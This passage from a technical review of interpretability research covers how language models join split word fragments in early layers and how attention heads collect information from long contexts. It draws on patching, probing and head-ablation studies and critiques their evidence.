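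When a split has higher canonicity, the model is also more likely to predict the same next token as it does for the whole word. Its top predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, which averaged 0.97, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth, which averaged 0.65. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model could represent a word adequately in a different direction, which would score as a partial failure on their measure.

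They then built pairs of split words that share one fragment. In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails:

| Shared fragment | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last | `po` + `or` (0.91) | `err` + `or` (0.48) |
| First | `fo` + `lder` (0.94) | `fo` + `od` (0.51) |

When a pair shares its last fragment, both runs start with identical embeddings at that fragment's position, where the model must assemble the word. Any difference there must come from the first fragment through attention. When a pair shares its first fragment, attention can copy nearly the same information in both runs, so the difference must come mostly from how the network processes the last fragment. Busigin and Pinter used about 6,400 pairs that shared the last fragment and 6,250 that shared the first.

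### Attention copies, the feed-forward part combines

With these pairs, activation patching can separate the two parts of a layer. In the first kind of pair, the experimenters ran `err` + `or`, replaced one component's output at `or` with its output from the `po` + `or` run, and let the rest of the network continue. If the component carries what matters, the final state should now resemble "poor", although the input still spells "error". The effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

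$$g=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where every $c$ measures similarity to the successful word, "poor" in this case.

Patching the attention output of layer 1, the network's second layer, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed $0.25/0.47\approx53\%$ of the gap, more than patching any other single component did. Patches before layer 1 had no effect, which fits the view of the first layer as an extension of the embedding. The layer 1 patch also made the model's top next token match the one for the successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. A patch from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

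When the pair shared its first fragment, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching the feed-forward output of layer 1 instead closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines it with the fragment already there.

Early attention also moves information between whole words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. By this measure, layer 1 attention matters about eight times as much for assembling a word as for placing a word in context.

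Three attention heads carry most of this signal. Patching one of them alone closes 17% of the gap and patching the other two together closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%, so their effects reinforce each other. The useful difference lies in the values the heads copy, since replacing queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. The heads' output is still far from a finished word, with a cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the whole-word token.

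The null result for attention patterns is unsurprising, because each input contained only a BOS token and the fragments, so a head at the last fragment had almost nothing else to attend to. In a log of thousands of tokens, the head must also identify which fragments belong together, and these patching experiments don't test that step.

Removing the feed-forward output of layer 1 at the last fragment reduced canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing it in layer 0, the first layer, had a similar effect, and removing it after layer 3 had little effect. Multiplying the layer 1 output by a factor between 0 and 4 changed canonicity smoothly, and canonicity was highest at the normal strength. Busigin and Pinter conclude that the feed-forward part composes the word continuously rather than looking up a stored one.

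This conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. Even if the feed-forward part retrieved a stored vector, gradually scaling that vector could produce a smooth response, because the scaling happens after the retrieval. A better test would be to change the input gradually, for example by blending the attention signal from `err` with the one from `po`, and check whether the output moves steadily or jumps from one word to the other.

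### Longer words and other models

Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at a word's last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, this was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words, so going from three tokens to six added only one layer.

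The middle fragments pass information along. When the experimenters corrupted the middle positions of a successful run, canonicity at the last position fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and those layers were roughly one layer later for each position further right. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-token word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate corruptions added together, so the positions can partly substitute for each other.

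Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers these steps took depended on how the model represents position. Models with rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotate queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Models with learned absolute positions add a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence. BLOOM uses a third method, ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

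| Position encoding | Models | Layer reached, two-token words | Layer reached, four-token words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J 6B, Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Model size, depth, training data and tokeniser don't divide the models this way. The most informative comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokeniser and a training corpus. GPT-J, which uses RoPE, assembles a two-token word by layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, takes until layer 5. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large, and nobody trained two versions of one model that differ only in position encoding. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token in a single step, whereas a model with learned positions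 first has to compute the order of the tokens. They describe this explanation as untested.

Longer words also take more layers to assemble. The paper places detokenisation in the first 6 to 30% of the layers, which roughly fits its results for two-token words. For four-token words, BLOOM reaches the 80% mark only at layer 17 of 30 and Pythia 1B at layer 6 of 16, both beyond that range. A model may therefore still be assembling a long identifier from a log after it has started other processing.

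### Splits that fail

Two ways of splitting "advanced" show how uneven this normalisation is. When Llama 2 7B receives `ad` and `vanced`, it predicts almost the same continuations as for the whole word, such as "technology". When it receives `advance` and `d`, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the final `d` as the beginning of "draft" or "diet". The second split fails even though it separates a verb from its ending and so looks better to a human reader.

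Other words behave the same way. "Shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split as `sh` + `own`, but only 0.29 when split as `show` + `n`. After `media` + `n`, the model's top prediction is "ation", which would complete "nation" instead of following "median". Whether two token sequences end up with the same representation therefore depends on the particular fragments as well as the spelling.

These failures don't indicate how often a model misreads ordinary text, because a tokeniser would normally give each of these words a single token. Words in tool output may be split in less familiar ways because they are in capitals, attached to an underscore or cut off at a line limit. But the tokeniser splits such strings consistently, so a model may have seen the same fragments together many times in training, an advantage that the artificial `err` + `or` lacks.

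Whether a split has succeeded is already visible in the early layers. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and computed the direction between the two groups' average hidden states,

$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}.$$

The probe scores a new split by how far its hidden state lies along this direction. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, it scored a randomly chosen successful split above a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time (this measure is called AUROC). A probe trained on split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 97%. The direction found on isolated words reached 91% on new words in sentences, so the early signs of success and failure are similar in isolated words and real text.

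The experimenters made the probe's task easier by leaving out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The probe could still become a useful way to detect, before the model writes anything, that it has probably misread a word.

The method's usefulness for tool output is uncertain because it requires words that have a single token. Hostnames, file paths and rare technical terms have no single-token version to compare against. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that detokenisation arguably matters most for rare words, technical terms and proper names, and that their experiments can't establish whether the same mechanism handles them. It may not, because the feed-forward part can learn to produce "table" from `ta` and `ble` only by seeing the word often in training. A hostname that exists at only one company won't appear often enough, so the model may have to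 keep its pieces and the links between them.

Misspellings are also harder because joining their tokens doesn't produce the correct word. Every split in these experiments still spells its word correctly, so the model only has to join the pieces. If a log contains "conection refused", the model has to use the surrounding words or what it has learned about similar errors to recover "connection". The canonicity measure could also test whether the model normalises misspellings, by comparing the state at the end of the misspelled word with the state for the correct word. A high value would be much better evidence that the model cleans its input than successful detokenisation is.

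### Lost at one position, kept at another

Two earlier studies examined the last fragment of words that the tokeniser does split. According to Busigin and Pinter's summary, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) showed that a word-level representation becomes readable there in the early to middle layers. Kamoda and colleagues add that the test was whether the word's original tokens could be recovered from a single hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues call the set of word representations an inner lexicon, which can contain words that the tokeniser's vocabulary lacks. These findings make it more likely that something similar to the two-step mechanism handles naturally split words, at least when they are familiar.

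Feucht and colleagues (2024) found that, in the early layers, information about a word's earlier tokens seems to disappear from the position of its last token, an effect they call token erasure. This seems to directly support the gist account, since the network appears to keep the word and discard the individual tokens.

However, the erasure happens at only one position. If a word enters as `ta` and `ble`, the state at `ble` may no longer show that `ta` came before it, but this can't affect the state at `ta`. The keys and values for `ta` stay in the KV cache, where later tokens can attend to them. In the first layer, they are computed directly from the embedding of `ta`, so the fragment's identity is still available there.

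Even at the last position, the "erased" information is probably still present but hard to read, because the injectivity theorem implies that different earlier fragments almost surely lead to different states.

In patching experiments on Llama 2 7B, changing the first fragment's state stops affecting the assembled word after layer 1 or 2. By then the last fragment's position has received the information from the first, but the first position still holds information. The model can therefore work with the assembled word and still copy the original characters. If a user asks it to repeat `db-7` exactly, for example, an attention head can read from the position of `db` to produce the first token of the answer, even if the state at `7` represents the whole hostname and no longer distinguishes its pieces.

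### How GPT-2's first layer finds the right fragment

Kamoda and colleagues investigated how a head finds matching fragments, the step that Busigin and Pinter's short inputs made trivial. They did so without running the model at all. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$, which layer normalisation divides by a scale $\sigma_i$. A head's score for how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore splits into separate terms:

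$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}.$$

$W$ and $b$ come from the head's trained weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term containing $e_iWe_j^{\top}$ depends, apart from the scaling, on which two tokens are involved, and the term containing $p_iWp_j^{\top}$ depends on their positions.

The token term favours fragments that belong together. For `iens`, the earlier token with the highest score in two of the heads is `sap`, which completes "sapiens". For `tarian` it is `Liber`. One head also links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". That head ranked tokens that form a real pair above other tokens with an average AUROC of 0.88. Four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5, the level of chance, so only some heads show this preference. The position terms favour nearby tokens whatever they are. Together,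 the terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to form a unit.

This analysis covers every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, so its result can't be an accident of the chosen prompts. But it only examines the attention scores of one layer, and high attention to `sap` doesn't prove that the model has built "sapiens". In Busigin and Pinter's experiments on two larger GPT-2 models, patching the last fragment's state closed only 2.3% of the gap after layer 1 and didn't reach 80% until layer 7. GPT-2 apparently begins attending to the right fragments long before it has assembled the word.

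The formula also suggests a problem with unfamiliar names. The token term reflects pairs that occurred together in training, so it may help little with the pieces of a new hostname. The model would then have to rely on the position terms, which favour nearby tokens. This would work for most identifiers, since their fragments are adjacent.

### From words to relations

To answer the question about the log, the model has to assemble the name `db-7` and also relate it to an error and a status code. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for a later stage that forms simple relations. They gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share no words but follow the same pattern, ABBA. At each layer, they trained a probe to recognise the pattern with one set of words and tested it with the other.

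The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where a second probe, trained to identify the visible word, did worse. In these layers, sequences with the same pattern also had more similar hidden states across the two vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues found broadly the same results in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

This is the clearest sign so far of normalisation beyond the level of words, because the shared representation can't come from shared tokens. But the fall in word identity doesn't show that the middle layers remove it. Both probes used only the update that a layer adds to the residual stream, $\Delta_\ell=h^{(\ell+1)}-h^{(\ell)}$, so the second probe fails if a middle layer doesn't write the word's identity again, even though the identity that earlier layers wrote may still be in the stream.

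Zhang and colleagues also tested which attention heads matter for reasoning. They scored each head by how the size of its output varied with that of other heads while the model solved ten school maths problems. A high score means that pairs of heads jointly carried information from one step to the next that neither carried alone. High-scoring heads were most common in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing heads at random reduced it moderately, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first reduced it the least. The scores are based on only ten problems, but this ordering supports the idea that they identify useful heads.

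The importance of the middle layers seems to contradict Lad and colleagues' finding that deleting one of them has little effect. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Lad and colleagues measured next-token prediction on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to guess from nearby words. Solving a maths problem takes several correct steps, and a small disturbance in one can make the answer wrong. Finding hosts with errors in a long log may be more like solving a maths problem than predicting ordinary text.

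In another test, Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only during prefill, then let the model generate normally. Skipping a middle layer changed the later computation more than skipping an outer one. The middle layers therefore compute something at the prompt's token positions that the model uses when it writes its answer. This supports a modest version of the parse-first account, although the test measured changes in hidden states and didn't check whether the answers became wrong.

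The pattern experiment used only single-token words, so it doesn't establish that the relational stage works with the output of detokenisation. Artificially splitting words could test this. In "cat dog dog cat", an experimenter could supply the first "dog" as one token and the second as two fragments. If the model assembles the second "dog" before comparing it with the first, the middle layers should still represent the pattern as ABBA when the split has high canonicity, but less reliably when the split has low canonicity.

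ABBA is also much simpler than a record because it depends only on which words are the same. In the log, the model has to connect different words that occur in the same record, such as `db-7` and `504`.

### Where the stage schemes disagree

The stages researchers identify depend on what they measure. The table compares the four stages with the three phases that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed based on the norm of the first token, and with the division of labour that Zhang and colleagues described.

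| Scheme | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Detokenisation | Feature engineering, then prediction ensembling | Residual sharpening |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Mixing | Compression | Refinement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preserving and routing | Forming relations | Preserving and routing |

The schemes match most closely at the end of the network. The refinement phase starts about 85% of the way through the layers, and in the four-stage scheme the neurons that promote particular tokens are most common at about the same point.

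The two accounts agree less about the middle layers. Lad and colleagues place an important change halfway through the network, where it begins to turn features into predictions. The compression phase starts before this point and continues after it. Both accounts can be right, because a very long vector at the first position can persist while the work at other positions changes. But the compression phase then doesn't correspond to a single task.

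The early layers are the most relevant to the parse-first account, and "preserving and routing" describes them poorly. In Llama 2 7B, for example, layer 1 combines two word fragments into something that neither contained. Zhang and colleagues measured activity while models generated answers to maths problems, and may have seen little word assembly because most of the words were already single tokens.

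The mixing phase is also hard to match with detokenisation. In Llama 3 8B, the massive activation that marks the end of mixing appears in the first layer. If this model needs several layers to join the fragments of a longer word, as Llama 2 7B does, then nearby tokens must keep exchanging information well into the compression phase. Busigin and Pinter didn't test Llama 3, and none of their twelve models has more than about 7 billion parameters. They also used only English words, so it is still unknown how quickly current large models assemble words in other languages, or identifiers in a log.

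## How attention heads collect information from a long context

Once a model has assembled `db-7` and `504` at their own positions, only attention can move that information to the position where the model writes its answer. In the all-at-once account, heads at the answer position read the original tokens directly, whereas in the gist account, the content of each passage first collects in a few positions and later tokens read it from there. Researchers have tested both routes by changing what particular positions and heads contribute.

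### Mood stored at a comma

Early evidence for such collecting points came from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and each story ends with "John feels very". The researchers measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "excited" and "nervous".

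Near the end of the story, several heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's taste in parties, even though a comma by itself expresses no sentiment. These heads wrote to the positions of the second "John" and "feels", and later heads read from those positions, so the information moved in several steps.

To test whether the commas stored information about the mood, the researchers replaced the value vectors at chosen positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that only the content each head read would change. Otherwise, later heads could have attended less to the altered commas. Replacing the vectors for the phrases and their commas together reduced the logit difference by 75%, compared with 38% for only the words before the commas and 37% for only the two commas.

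In a second version, each preference ended in a period, and the researchers inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a sentence about a red hat. They reported the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{change in logit difference from patching the periods}}{\text{change in logit difference from patching the phrases before them}} .$$

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Ratio | Periods' share, if the two effects add up |
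|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 added tokens, the periods mattered 15% more than the phrases. But the ratio doesn't measure how much information a period holds or how accurate the model is. It can rise because the periods' effect grows or because the phrases' effect shrinks, and Tigges and colleagues report only the ratio. The ratio also depends on the wording. In the story with commas, the same calculation gives $37/38\approx0.97$ without any added text, more than three times the starting value for periods. Since 22 tokens is about one sentence, the trend is weak evidence about a log of thousands of tokens.

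The researchers also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. They removed the direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative sentiment. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. They conclude that commas carried nearly half of the effect (18 of 38 points). The logit difference fell by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, which puts the commas' share at about a quarter. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%, so the commas' contribution is real on either measure.

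Sentiment is unusually easy to summarise because one number along one direction captures most of it. The closest equivalent in a log is severity. A model could plausibly store at a newline token the fact that the line was an error, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to store a timestamp such as 09:14:12 there too.

### Punctuation in later models

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) noticed that Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended heavily to punctuation and newlines while reading a maths problem. They built *SepLLM* on the idea that punctuation stores the text before it. In this system, each token can attend only to the first few tokens in the text (which serve as attention sinks), all earlier separators such as commas and newlines, and a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The software drops all other tokens from the KV cache. A separator can still attend to the segment just before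 it because those tokens are recent when the model processes the separator.

On a set of school maths problems (GSM8K), SepLLM more than halved the cache of a Llama-3-8B model with comparable performance. It also worked on existing models without further training. This makes it a rough version of the blocking experiment for the gist account, since it removes most of the distant original tokens and keeps the separators.

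However, maths prompts of this kind usually begin with several worked examples, whose details the model can lose without harm. The problem it has to solve may lie mostly within the recent tokens. A question about a number in the first worked example would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues also trained models with the restriction in place. These models had to store whatever they needed in the separators, so their success is evidence that transformers can learn to do this, but little evidence that ordinary models do.

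The pattern also varies widely between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the hidden states of all periods and question marks to zero, or kept only those and zeroed the rest. If punctuation stores everything the model needs, the first change should ruin the answer and the second should leave it intact. Both happened in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

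Even the result for GPT-2 is weaker than it looks. The question mark is close to where the model gives its answer, so the question mark's hidden state in late layers would probably contain the answer whether or not punctuation has any special role. Periods alone were enough at layer 7. In layers 0 to 4, the model failed without periods, but periods alone were not enough.

The zeros themselves may also disturb the network. At layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when the researchers kept only the question mark, but badly when they kept every token except the periods, even though this preserved much more of the original information. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. If so, GPT-2's good answers from the question mark alone depend on conditions that never occur in normal use.

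### Gather, then aggregate

A more detailed account of how summaries form and how later tokens use them comes from Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They call the mechanism gather-and-aggregate. It is easiest to follow on a list of keys and values:

```
db-2:503
db-5:200
db-7:504
The value of the key 'db-7' is
```

1. At the newline that ends each line, a gather head attends back to the tokens of that line. It adds a weighted combination of their values to the newline's residual stream, so the third newline now holds something like "db-7, 504". All the newlines can do this in parallel.
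2. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the last token of the prompt compares its query with the keys of the newlines. By this layer, the query can reflect that the question is about `db-7`.
3. The aggregate head puts most of its weight on the third newline and copies that summary into the last position.
4. The remaining layers turn the copied information into the next token, `504`.

Because the question comes later, each newline's summary has to include the status code in case the answer requires it.

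Bick and colleagues observed these attention patterns on multiple-choice questions, where the newline after each option gathers that option's text and letter. On key-value lists of random words and numbers, they measured only how removing heads changed accuracy. The newline summaries in the example above are therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gather head is in layer 16 and the aggregate head in layer 17, about halfway through the network. The researchers tested the mechanism by restricting the gather head to reading within each option and the aggregate head to reading the options' final tokens. They report that this didn't reduce accuracy on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The final tokens must therefore hold enough information for the aggregate head to choose an answer. But the earlier layers were unrestricted, so many other heads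 may have helped put that information there.

### Removing one head

Bick and colleagues pruned the same model by deleting layers from the end for as long as the MMLU score stayed high, which left layers 0 to 17. They then removed all the heads in the last two remaining layers except the gather head and the aggregate head.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
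| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the pruned model needed both heads. In the six knowledge tests, including HellaSwag, the model doesn't have to pick a letter because the researchers compare the probabilities of whole answers.

Pruning makes a single head look more important than it is in the full model, because it removed fourteen later layers and 62 other heads, any of which might have done the same job. In the intact model, disabling ten retrieval heads lowered the MMLU score only from 68.1% to 61.9%, while disabling twenty lowered it to 38.1%. The pruned model's stable knowledge score is also weak evidence that the heads affect only retrieval. Guessing would score about 33% on average across the six tests, so the pruned model had little knowledge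 left to lose. The intact model provides better evidence, because disabling the twenty heads lowered its knowledge score only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

The multiple-choice format also limits the conclusion. A model may work out that the answer is "Access Point" and still score at chance because it can't connect this text to the letter B. The options are also short, clearly labelled and separated by newlines, which suits a mechanism that summarises each line. Format mattered on another test, ARC-Challenge, where Bick and colleagues found that disabling twenty heads lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% when they compared the answers' probabilities, but from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to reply in a conversation.

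Key-value lists are closer to tool output, and the effects there are smaller. With twenty pairs, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time. Removing the gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. The aggregate head mattered more, perhaps because several heads can fill the newlines with information.

These figures come from a prompt that ended without a space, so the model had to judge unnatural continuations like "is84". With a normal space, single heads had similar effects only on much longer lists. The paper's list of the 50 most important heads for this task in Llama-3.1-8B includes neither of the two. This is inconsistent with the reported fall to 62%, which would put the aggregate head near the top.

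Bick and colleagues also tested the intact models on SWDE, a benchmark for extracting facts from web pages. Disabling thirty heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 90.8% to 74.0% and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's from 85.8% to 47.5%. The larger model can apparently still extract most facts without its best-known retrieval heads.

A more direct test of the gist account comes from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B in which the researchers replaced attention with recurrent layers. These layers keep a running summary of fixed size and can't return to earlier tokens. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tasks, close to the original's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with the original's 67%. Restoring the single aggregate head raised the MMLU score to 44%, and restoring another head in the same layer raised it to 50%. Access to individual positions was clearly better than a running summary for choosing among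 the options.

### Examples that depend on earlier examples

Information also collects at places other than punctuation. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B works out the task in a prompt with several solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by an unsolved one. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced A's keys and values with those from a prompt of random words, but only when computing B's attention to A.

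The simplest circuit tested treats the examples separately. Information flows from each input word ("France") to its output word ("Paris"), and then from all the output words and the new country to the last position of the prompt. This circuit kept at least 85% of the model's full accuracy on three of five tasks. On the other two, naming capitals and capitalising words, it kept less than 60%.

With ten examples in the prompt, adding links from earlier examples to later ones brought accuracy to at least 90% of the full model's on all five tasks. These links were mostly in the lower half of the network, while the last position collected the results in the middle and upper layers. The model therefore adjusts each example using the earlier ones, then combines them.

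Information collected at the output words here. Cutting the links through the separators inside and between examples did little harm, though it should have done more if punctuation stored context as a general rule. The separators mattered more when the examples were ambiguous. In one past-tense test, seven of the ten examples were verbs like "put", which could also be examples of plain copying. The full model scored 95%, compared with 85% without the separators and 56% with only the simplest circuit. Where information collects can therefore depend on the prompt, even within one model.

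The ambiguous prompts also show that a segment's summary can contain information from outside that segment. The researchers took the keys and values that the last position read at the clear examples and replaced them with versions from a prompt in which every example was clear. Accuracy fell sharply, although the replacements described the correct task. In the original prompt, the clear examples' hidden states must have reflected the misleading examples before them, and the model relied on that information to identify the right task. The representation of a log line might likewise depend on the lines before it.

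The last position received only the gist of the examples. Swapping in examples with different words but the same task barely changed accuracy. However, these tasks require only a gist, because a model doesn't need to remember "Paris" from an example to give the capital of Japan. With a log, the model has to retain the particular host because that is the answer.

### Retrieval heads

A model that has to repeat an exact string needs the original tokens or something equally detailed. Wu and colleagues (2024) coined the term "retrieval heads" for attention heads that frequently copy tokens from the context into the output. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, studied when these heads are active. They hid a sentence such as "The magic word is [random identifier]" in a long, unrelated text, then asked the model for the magic word, which it couldn't guess from its knowledge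 of language.

Let $a_i^{h,t}$ be the weight that head $h$ puts on position $i$ at generation step $t$, and let $i^*$ be the position with the highest weight. The head's score is

$$S(h,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i^*\in I_{\text{needle}} \text{ and } x_{i^*}=\hat y_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $I_{\text{needle}}$ is the set of positions in the hidden sentence, $x_{i^*}$ is the token at $i^*$ and $\hat y_t$ is the token the model generates. A head therefore scores 1 if it attends most to the very token that the model is about to write, at the right place in the text. Wu and colleagues averaged such scores over many samples and, as Bick and colleagues report, found that fewer than 5% of heads were critical for retrieval.

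Lin and colleagues looked at individual steps instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads scored 1 at each step, but 238 did so at least once. This is compatible with the 5% figure, since many heads may copy a token occasionally without being important on average.

The researchers measured how much the active set changes using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The similarity between consecutive steps was 0.28, so with 13 heads in each set, five or six stayed active from one token to the next. The similarity between the active heads and the 20 with the best average scores was 0.35, which Lin and colleagues describe as low.

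But a set of 13 can't reach a similarity of 1 with a set of 20. Even if it lay entirely inside the larger set, the similarity would be only 0.65. If the two sets share $k$ heads, then

$$\frac{k}{13+20-k}=0.35,$$

which gives $k\approx8.6$. By this rough calculation from averages, about two thirds of the active heads belong to the fixed top 20. The same calculation gives similar shares for the other four models in the study. Retrieval does vary from step to step, but much of the variation is in which familiar heads are active.

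Lin and colleagues also disabled the active heads at each step and had the model generate the token again. With 20 disabled, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Other heads became active in their place, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of the top 20, but they couldn't restore the answer. Disabling the same number of generally important heads did less damage. This comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them at each step for already pointing at the correct token, but it is still good evidence that copying the identifier depends on heads that read the original positions.

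On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several places, the researchers used a broader score that measures the share of a head's attention going to the relevant facts, excluding the attention sink and the most recent tokens. The active heads again changed from step to step, and disabling them hurt performance more than disabling fixed ones.

Tracking these changes had a less consistent practical benefit. One system used active heads to select which parts of the context the model could read while it answered. With Llama-3.1-8B, 45.6% of answers were exact when the system used the heads that a probe predicted would be active, compared with 39.8% when it used a fixed set. With Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set did better, at 42.8% compared with 38.4%.

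### Summaries and original tokens in one model

The studies of punctuation and of retrieval heads seem to support opposite accounts, partly because each method can detect only one route. The retrieval score requires a head to attend most to the token that the model writes next. A head that reads a summary from a newline scores zero because the model isn't writing a newline, even if the summary determines the answer. Conversely, a multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so the model rarely has to copy a long string.

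A model can use both the summaries stored at newlines and the original tokens, because the KV cache keeps both. In the comma experiment, each route accounted for about half of the effect on the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B can use newline summaries to answer multiple-choice questions and can also copy random identifiers token by token.

In the monitoring log, the two routes could also work together. Suppose the model has written `db-` and needs the host's number. A head that only looks for earlier occurrences of `db-` finds both db-2 and db-7. Line summaries could identify which record the model should report next, and a retrieval head could then copy the `7` from its original position. No study has traced this combination in a log.

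An experimenter could separate the two routes by running the model on a second log in which the host in the JSON record is db-9. They could test the summary by patching only the value vectors of the newline after that record, with attention weights fixed, and test direct copying by patching only those of the original host tokens. If the newline patch changed whether the record counts as an error but not the host in the model's answer, the model would be using the summary to select the record and the original tokens to produce the host name.

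This division of labour fits the evidence better than either account alone. The strict gist account can't easily explain how a model copies a random identifier exactly from a long text. The all-at-once account leaves out the work of earlier layers, which have already collected information at some of the positions that later heads read.

### Attending to the right tool and choosing the wrong one

Even when a head attends to the right part of the context, the model may not use the information there. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined this in models that choose a tool from a list of definitions in the prompt. Three models with up to 8 billion parameters attempted 300 real tasks each and chose the wrong tool 198 times in total. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's definition received more attention than any other candidate's, compared with the 21% expected from picking a definition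 at random.

Chen concludes that the failure happens when the model turns what it has read into a choice. Moving the correct definition to the top of the list repaired only 18% of the failures, and repeating it repaired 17%. Adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct definition repaired 91%.

The last figure is less surprising than it seems, because the intervention used the correct answer and was extremely strong. Adding $\delta$ to a segment's scores changes its share of attention from $p$ to

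$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta}+1-p}.$$

Chen used $\delta=8$, which raises a share of 1% to about 97%. When the models wrote complete tool calls freely, a boost of this size reduced the accuracy of the tool names from 93% to 20%. A boost of $\delta=2$, which raises 1% to about 7%, corrected 67% of the wrong names and made 4% of the correct ones wrong. It did not improve the arguments overall.

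The models' attention may also have been less accurate than the 80% suggests, because that figure averages over heads and layers. Chen boosted attention at different depths in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models behind that figure, and in Qwen2.5-3B, which isn't one of them. Boosting attention only in the last quarter of the layers worked best, while boosting it in either of the first two quarters made the correct choice less likely. A few late heads could therefore have caused the failure by attending to the wrong tool, even if most of the network attended to the right one.

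A more general objection to treating attention weights as explanations is that a head's output also depends on the value vectors. For each position it reads, the head adds $a_{ij}v_j$ to its output. A weight of 0.7 on an attention sink whose value vector has length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.07. A weight of 0.2 on `504`, whose value vector has length 2, contributes one of length 0.4, almost six times as long. Tigges and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector when they plotted attention to commas.

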